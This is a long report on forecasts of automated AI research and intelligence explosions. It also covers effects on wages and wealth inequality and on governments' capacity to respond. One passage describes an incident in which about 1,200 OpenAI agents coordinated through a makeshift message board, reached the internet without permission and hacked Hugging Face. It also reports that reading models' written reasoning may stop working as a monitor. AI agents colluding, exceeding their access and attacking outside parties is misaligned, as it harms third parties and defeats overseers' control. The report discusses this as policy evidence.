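For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is weak evidence of what researchers in general think, because only one in seven of those invited took part and Field and colleagues recruited some of them through papers on self-improving AI.

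The interviews are more useful for showing the order in which researchers expected events to happen. Seventeen described AI getting better at coding, then at AI research. Field and colleagues divide this progression into three stages, in which AI first speeds researchers up, then handles parts of projects by itself, and finally runs the whole research cycle.

AI has reached the first stage and much of the second. One researcher imagined a tool that would make their coding five times as fast, and by October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about twelvefold, though such estimates are unreliable. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September. Four interviewees anticipated AI completing research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's latest time horizon is about 40 hours, but OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks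 without help. AI has not reached the third stage, because people still set most of the direction.

The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, four expected public release and half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. One reason for keeping them was that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If companies hold such models back, outside forecasters will see progress late. Anthropic, for example, was already using Claude Mythos Preview internally six weeks before announcing it.

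### How a timeline model works

The AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models progress toward full research automation as a series of milestones. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

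Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, offer a simple way to date the first of these. They start from coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and assume that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other current uplifts and doubling times, with the required uplift still at 20.

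| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

All these inputs have some support. METR's developer trial suggested an uplift of up to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in April. The group calculated a doubling time of 3.5 months from staff surveys, after adjusting for an unusually strong model. The arrival date therefore varies by two years depending on which evidence the forecaster trusts.

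The full model extends the forecast to the superhuman AI researcher, which requires "research taste", or skill at choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. As AI takes over coding and then these decisions, algorithms improve faster, though a company must train a new model to get the full benefit. The forecasting model also uses projections of computing power and staff. Many of the numbers are guesses, so each forecaster gives ranges for them. The group runs many simulations with values from those ranges, and the spread of arrival dates is the forecast.

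The group can also set the automated-coder threshold using time horizons or AI companies' revenue. In August all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that their existing views could have subconsciously biased those choices.

### *AI 2027* compared with events

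The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would be slower.

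Until November, AI progress was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, their group put it at 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5% against a predicted 85%. The group also conceded that its prediction of a consolidated Chinese AI programme in mid-2026 looked wrong.

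Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This is the measure closest to the research feedback loop, and it fell far below the 65% average, much of which came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A defender of the scenario replied that AI companies' revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction, is also some evidence of real capability.

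### The November revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic then suggested that AI's contribution was ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. The arithmetic is roughly METR's 1.9-fold pace multiplied out with its guess that AI caused 80% of the increase:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

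凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his forecast") reports that in *AI 2027*, research does not reach this speed until about April 2027, two years after the scenario came out. Anthropic seems to have reached it in 19 months, about 125% of the predicted pace. Either AI's usefulness in research rose extremely fast during 2026 or the earlier estimates were poor. Both are plausible, since the group had little direct evidence before METR's visit.

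In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the group's own model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had also given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In the November update, all the forecasters thought one would probably arrive in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slowed development substantially. The dates they calculated depend on the method.

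| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

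The last method gives the earliest date, partly because it lets automation accelerate progress further. But it also relies on the few simulations that happened to match METR's findings, fewer than one in 25 even with Kokotajlo's inputs. If the model leaves out something important, filtering will select simulations that matched those findings for the wrong reason.

One warning sign is that AI in the typical surviving simulation had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In the TASTE study, though, the best model was well below experienced researchers at choosing between safety proposals. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but on tasks with checkable answers. When the group also required simulations to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

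Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model had failed because of badly chosen inputs or because of its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The February date is hard to trust because they produced it with the same model without knowing what had gone wrong.

### How much independent evidence is there?

Several of these methods share evidence. The 1.7-fold speed-up depends on METR's partly redacted assessment, and the staff reports and automation shares also come from Anthropic. If AI accounted for only 44% of the acceleration, as in Tadepalli's calculation, the same formula would give a speed-up of 1.4 rather than 1.7.

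Forecasters outside the group also revised their views after reading METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. These revisions show that the assessment is persuasive, but they are not separate pieces of evidence about AI because they all respond to the same document.

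Mowshowitz thinks many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. But he worries that some are overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Kokotajlo's own forecasts have moved in both directions. While the group was writing *AI 2027*, his median date for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. By early 2026 he expected that automating coding alone would take until 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than previously assumed. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but changes this large suggest that the latest date could easily move again.

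### The case against timeline models

One of the most detailed critiques came from the blogger titotal, who examined the model behind *AI 2027* and advised readers to choose plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that people should not trust the model completely, but argued that "the alternative to modeling is vibes". An explicit model at least lets critics find its mistakes, and they have found some, including a published curve that did not match the model's calculations. By February 2026, the time horizon was growing at 66% of the faulty curve's pace and 104% of a corrected curve's pace.

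The original model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had long allowed for undiscovered mistakes. In August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. Three months later, the new model's forecast turned out to have been too slow, so adding time for unknown errors is not always cautious.

Forecasters who take fast AI progress seriously have done well recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers one short period of unusually fast progress, so it would favour optimists even if they had no special insight.

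Their forecasts have also been much more accurate about AI than about its consequences. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and found that most of its technical predictions held up, such as chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. Forecasters may therefore be right about when AI will automate research but wrong about how governments will react.

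### How far apart the forecasters are

| Forecasters | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AGI around 2050, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI around 2047, if it arrives by 2100 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

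The panel's experts and superforecasters now give similar forecasts, which are decades later than the modellers'. Some of the gap comes from differences in the questions. The modellers assume that companies move as fast as they technically can, while the panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and convincing to a majority of panellists. These conditions could explain a delay of several years, but probably not two decades. The median expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The modellers give a higher chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

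The panel answered before METR's assessment, so it may predict earlier dates in its next forecasts. But new evidence about AI may not resolve disagreement about how faster progress would affect the world. In the 2025 pilot, METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The median expert gave each event a probability above 18%, while the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume that AI progress was three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them remained. Superforecasters still expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the upheaval.

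## Consequences for wealth inequality

Automation could widen inequality at any speed, because it moves income from people who work to people who own machines. Faster AI research would make this shift happen sooner, and in some models the pace also determines whether wages rise or fall during the transition. The clearest sign of an effect so far is weak employment among young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Most of this weakness appeared before the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

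### When machines replace workers

An economy's income goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. Workers in rich countries have long received roughly 60%. What happens to this share as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily capital can replace labour. In the standard model,

labour's share = 1 / (1 + R × k^((σ − 1)/σ))

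R is capital income divided by wage income at the start, and k is capital per worker divided by its starting level. Accumulating capital raises labour's share of income if σ is below 1 and lowers it if σ is above 1. For example, if workers start with 60% of income and capital per worker quadruples, R is two-thirds and k is 4.

| σ | Labour's share afterwards | Change in wages | Change in owners' income |
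|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | +104% | −49% |
| 2 | 43% | +40% | +180% |

When σ is 0.5, machines need people, as delivery vans need drivers. Adding vans makes drivers scarce, so drivers' pay doubles, while competition among van owners lowers their total earnings. When σ is 2, many vans can drive themselves, and most of the gain goes to the van owners.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell (an economist at Epoch AI) and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not easily replaced labour in the United States. But those estimates come from an economy where machines need people to run them. Trammell and Patel expect the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) to rise above 1 once AI and robots can run without people.

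Wages rise in both rows of the table, so a falling labour share does not necessarily make workers poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of US income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that a further fall would raise average wages. A further fall would also raise inequality, because relatively few people own much capital. The past fall is disputed. Alex Imas, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the economics of AGI, told Patel about research in which the fall disappears when the same accounting rules are used for the whole period.

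### Why the pace matters for wages

The formula assumes that capital grows while technology stays the same, but AI also changes which tasks machines can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines can do a growing share of tasks. Automation tends to raise wages by increasing output, but it also tends to lower them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. Investment in more machines then pushes wages back up, because the work that only people can do becomes scarce again.

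In their starting figures, machines can do 61% of tasks. If that rises to 70% with no new investment, output increases by 19% but wages fall by 17%. Restoring wages would take about 20% more capital, or six years of capital growth at 3% a year. Investment can therefore keep up if the automation takes ten years, but if it takes one year, wages fall before they recover.

In the long run, what matters in the model is how quickly machines take over the tasks that people still do. If some tasks always remain, Korinek and Suh's equations and parameters give these results:

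| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 14% | 8% a year |
| Over 18% | None, after a fall to a fixed floor |

Faster automation therefore helps workers up to a point and hurts them beyond it. That point depends on how fast the economy can accumulate capital, and the model's figure of 18% a year is far above any rate in the historical record. At ordinary rates of investment, automation would start to hurt wages at a much slower pace.

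Korinek and Suh also simulate four scenarios. In those where wages collapse, wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
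| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

Some tasks always need people in both the "business as usual" and "bout of automation" scenarios, so the difference between them comes from the pace of automation. In the two AGI scenarios, a slower pace only postpones the collapse.

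A research feedback loop could speed up automation and also make every worker and machine more productive. The four scenarios leave out this productivity gain. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research too, wages eventually grew faster and faster, even if automation had already made human labour plentiful. But a fixed supply of an essential resource, such as minerals, had the opposite effect. With a tenth of income going to the owners of that resource, wages peaked after about ten years, even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects, so their model cannot show which would be stronger.

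A government could protect wages by limiting automation. In the 20-year scenario, limits starting in year 14 would keep wages growing. They would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would lose almost all the output it could have had without them.

### Would wealth concentrate?

Falling wages would matter much less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that receives all the income, so it cannot show who would gain.

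Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, but will be right once machines can do all the work.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

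The mix of assets that people actually own would make wealth inequality worse. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house is of little use for building robots or running AI. Company shares would gain much more value, but they are distributed very unequally, with a Gini coefficient well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022.

Fast growth would also make fortunes diverge sooner. Suppose one family reinvests all its capital income and another reinvests 80%. The ratio between their fortunes would take about 72 years to double at a 5% annual return, but only about 15 years at 30%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) also finds that deeper automation concentrates wealth faster and shortens the period in which governments can intervene cheaply. But the simulation assumes a link between wealth concentration and capital's share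 of income, so it does little to test whether automation would have this effect.

The concern is mainly relative wealth. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell notes that in the simplest models, wages rise even when machines can do everything people can, because people still have a comparative advantage in some tasks. But he thinks wages could conceivably fall to zero.

#### Obsolescence and human services

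In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share may rise but doubts that it will approach 100%. Unless labour becomes worthless, a share near 100% would require capital to accumulate without limit, and so to keep earning enough to cover depreciation and the return that savers demand. Rapid progress makes this harder by making old equipment obsolete. A $100 chip that earns $30 in a year makes its owner $20 if it loses 10% of its value over that year, but nothing if better chips cut its value by 30%. A faster research loop could therefore reduce the returns to AI capital, although investors who can afford the newest chips might still grow richer relative to everyone else.

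Other economists expect people to spend more on human services as automated goods get cheaper. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares this to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. As food became cheap, people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things. Imas thinks people will increasingly want products whose value depends on a human being, such as teaching, care and craft. In one of his experiments, people valued an art print made by a person 44% more if it was the only copy, but the increase was only 21% for a print made with AI. He accepts that labour's share of income may shrink, but does not accept that it will disappear.

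In the interview with Patel, Trammell answers that automation also creates new things to buy. A Mongolian herder centuries ago might have predicted that rich descendants would tire of horses and yogurt and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people bought cars, computers and medicines. The people who save the most may also prefer more robots to more services, and over time they would own most of the wealth. The argument depends on how demand will change, and Imas says economists lack the data to predict that.

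#### Competition and taxes

AI companies might not keep much of the gain. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mostly to the people and firms that used it, with social media, whose profits went to the platforms. Free or cheap models that closely follow the best ones would make AI more like electricity. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the pace of progress doubles and the delay stays the same, four months will equal eight months of progress at the old rate. A feedback loop inside the leading companies could widen their advantage even if competitors copied them as quickly as before.

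Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on capital, preferably a worldwide one, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Fast growth makes it harder for one country to impose such a tax alone. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes roughly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes no more than a year.

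Albrecht objects that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as firms still need them. In the table at the start of this section, quadrupling capital doubles wages when σ is 0.5, so a tax that discouraged investment would hold wages down. This is a good argument against imposing a heavy tax too early, but it weakens as machines become able to work without people. A fast transition would leave governments little time to judge when to impose one.

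Rapid automation may have a political advantage, because a sudden loss of jobs is more likely to provoke a response. Imas cites American telephone operators, whose jobs automation gradually eliminated between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but at lower pay. He fears a similar "drip" more than a sharp rise in unemployment, which governments might treat as an emergency, as they did during the pandemic.

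### Jobs, pay and ownership so far

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll records of millions of American workers. It found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. This figure is relative, so if employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the most exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

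Other studies partly support this result:

- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points for graduates in the most exposed subjects, and their earnings by 13%. Part of the reason was that more of them went into lower-paying industries.
- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Total employment at firms that used AI heavily was not significantly different from that at other firms.
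- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

These findings are compatible, because a graduate who takes a worse job in another field still counts as employed. The findings fit Imas's "drip" better than a sudden shock.

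The evidence on pay is less consistent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The effect was largest for the lowest earners, and the paper detected no effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had found in the previous version of their study that firms adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay. Edlich and Slok compared whole occupations, which could hide job losses among the youngest workers, but that would not explain why the studies disagree about wages.

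Very little of this can be due to faster AI research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already found a 16% gap in data through September 2025, just before the speed-up at Anthropic. The two versions may not be exactly comparable, but most of the gap had clearly opened by then. The later widening could equally reflect firms learning to use older models. Interest rates also rose sharply after 2021, although *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a note by the same three economists, argues that higher rates do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so unevenly.

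Much of the concentration in ownership data predates modern AI. Trammell and Patel report that private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Ordinary savers usually cannot invest in such companies, so founders, early employees and large investors receive most of the gains from these companies' fastest growth. Trammell expects OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public soon, which would help later buyers but would not undo those early gains.

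AI revenue is concentrated in a few companies but is still small compared with the economy. At the end of 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI equalled about 0.1% of US GDP. Rising share prices have probably done more to widen wealth gaps, because few people own most shares. Some of the rise in prices may reflect investors' hopes for faster research, but it is hard to separate those from hopes for AI in general.

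### Inequality between countries

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had plenty of workers who could produce much more once they had modern equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this advantage, because companies would no longer have a reason to move factories to where labour is cheap. Each country's income would then depend mainly on how much capital it already had.

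Natural resources would help some countries, such as the Gulf states whose energy attracts data centres. But resources account for only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

The supply chain for AI is also concentrated. The leading companies mentioned so far are American, while the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and manufacturing equipment from the Netherlands. Countries such as India and Nigeria own little of this supply chain, and automation in rich countries could reduce demand for their exports. Imas's hopeful account of human services applies less well to them, because it relies on customers whose incomes are already rising.

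Open models would let poor countries use much of the technology without building it. Imas points out that mobile banking is more widespread in Nigeria than in Germany, and AI might similarly let countries skip a stage of development. A clinic with few doctors could gain more from a cheap diagnostic model than a well-staffed hospital. But a free model still needs chips and electricity, and a country that rents the chips from abroad pays part of its gains to their owners.

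Trammell would therefore prioritize buying shares in the world economy, through national investment funds or subsidies for citizens' savings, while also training people to use AI. Fast growth would make even small investments valuable. At an annual return of 5%, $100 grows to about $265 in 20 years, and at 30% it grows to about $19,000. That could end much poverty, but it would not close the gap with rich countries, whose much larger investments would grow at least as fast.

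## Consequences for governments' capacity to respond

Taxes on capital, limits on automation and national investment funds would work only if governments acted in time. Institutions are slow, but their speed isn't fixed, and they can make some of the slowest decisions in advance. Faster AI research therefore wouldn't necessarily leave every law further out of date, though many people worry that it would.

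### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know its effects well enough to choose a better one. By the time they do, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

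Suppose the effects of a new AI system become clear after three years, and firms depend on it too heavily to give it up after six. A government that starts work on a law when the effects are clear, and takes four years to pass and enforce it, will be a year late. If the effects become clear and firms become dependent in half the time, but the law still takes four years, the government will be two and a half years late.

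Faster AI research would not necessarily bring both dates forward, because firms have been slow to adopt AI. If firms still took six years to become dependent on AI, the government would have just as much time to act, but its law might describe systems no longer in use. The dilemma is worse for harms that do not require wide adoption, such as cyberattacks.

### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, until August 2026. The table compares the Act's progress with METR's time horizon for the best AI systems.

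| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Best time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law | Seconds |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament approves it | About 4 minutes |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models | About 2 hours |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | More than 12 hours |

The original proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to work out rules for such models while negotiating the rest of the proposal. The whole process took 63 months. If AI had progressed at twice its old pace throughout, it would have made more than ten years of ordinary progress in that time.

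The EU AI Act still applies to models that nobody had imagined in 2021, because it sets duties for a whole class of technology. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A fixed threshold goes out of date faster when research speeds up. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then in three years matching a model that is at the threshold today will take only a 27th of the computing power, well below the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it will take a thousandth. The largest new models would still be covered, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

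A bigger gap for the research feedback loop is companies' internal use of their models before release. Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU, where the leading companies do most of their research.

### Remedies with slow steps

Some defences would lag even if governments passed laws instantly. In the virus and vaccine example from Chan and colleagues, the gap could be large.

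Faster design helps defenders less than attackers because more of the defenders' work comes after design. Suppose it takes a year to design either a virus or a vaccine against it, and another year to make the vaccine and give it to people. If attackers produce one virus a year, about two will lack a widely available vaccine at any time. If AI cuts the design time to a month for both sides, each vaccine arrives in 13 months instead of 24, but attackers could produce a virus every month, so about 13 would lack a vaccine. This example exaggerates the attackers' advantage, since real attackers would also face slow laboratory work.

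Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace with each other in mostly digital fields such as cybersecurity. An AI system that finds a flaw can often write the fix too. But someone still has to install the fix, and a hospital may be unable to switch off old equipment, or to change it without the manufacturer's approval.

Governments can complete some slow steps before they know the exact threat, such as acquiring protective equipment and building spare vaccine factories, which would be useful against many viruses. The order in which AI capabilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that models capable of helping with biological weapons could arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

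### Checks on power within a state

A government might also use advanced AI against its own country's institutions. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between branches of government work only while no one is vastly better than everyone else at thinking and carrying out plans. A leader or company with secret access to a much better system could, for example, use it to persuade key decision-makers before courts or legislators knew it existed.

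Automation could also weaken the check that comes from governments needing people to carry out their orders. Suppose an unlawful order requires 100 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If AI does most of the work and only five officials remain, the chance falls to 23%.

Slow adoption protects against this danger, since a state that takes a decade to replace its computer systems will not automate its civil service in a year. But a small security agency could adopt AI much faster than the rest of the government. Chan and colleagues suggest giving AI tools to the institutions that check the executive, requiring government AI systems to follow the law, and giving citizens' groups timely access to AI that can help them detect and contest abuses.

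Attempts to control AI can create the same problem. Chan and colleagues point out that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

### Can governments see the loop?

A faster loop could make public information less useful even if companies published it as promptly as before. Brinsa describes the delay between staff starting to use a model and its disclosure as the window in which oversight "either happens or doesn't". Suppose that delay is four months. If the next model takes six months, outsiders learn about the first before its successor is in use, but if it takes three, the successor is already helping with research by then.

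#### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, which the company does not think it has. The second is to observe or expect two years of ordinary progress in a single year. For the second, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

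Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. By its own definition, this means it thinks further acceleration is likely. But Zinner notes that it did not say how much acceleration it expects, when, or from which models, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw.

Acting on expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores show how productive research was months ago. In a filing on 26 October, for example, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In a filing a week later, it added that this had already happened.

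The date when Anthropic crossed the threshold is disputed. METR thought it plausible that the company had already done so by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. An early crossing would not mean that the July models were dangerous, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

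Zinner found the November decision in a securities filing and found no separate announcement of it on Anthropic's website. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks to investors, so securities law may have done more than any AI law to make this information public.

#### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and an EU code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in AI research or do not specify which measurements to report. A company can therefore comply without disclosing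 how much of its research is done by AI or how fast its algorithms are improving.

Reports would also have to be frequent. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. A regulator that received a report each March would not have seen the increase until the following year.

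Legal requirements could have drawbacks, however. Some participants in Toner's workshop with experience in government valued the information that companies already shared informally with officials. Toner and colleagues warn that mandatory disclosure could give companies' lawyers more say over what staff share, and that fixed requirements could become outdated. They suggest two tiers, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, because most existing protections cover only illegal conduct, and an alarming acceleration might be legal.

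### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI's response to a security incident in July 2026 is some of the best evidence about how slowing down works in practice. About 1,200 of its agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

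On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with much stricter controls. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and the computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August, though smaller runs and other research continued.

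A second restriction had a very different effect. On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while that allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The other models must therefore have started with about three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

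The restriction may still have slowed the most worrying research, if the other models were less capable or the replacement experiments less valuable, but one week of data is too little to tell. A rule that covers one class of model will probably move much of the research elsewhere, whereas the July shutdown temporarily reduced the total because it affected the whole training service. Neither measure delayed the product for long, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

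Safety measures can also slow research without pausing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitoring covered every experiment, the same budget would pay for about 83% as many experiments. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, algorithmic progress would be about 9% slower, which is small compared with a doubling of the pace.

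The harder problem is that monitoring may stop working. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks companies can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants companies' safety frameworks to become mandatory. Without such rules, a company that slows down may fall behind. Anthropic, for example, responded to OpenAI's changes by saying it did not need to slow down.

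### Proposals and bills

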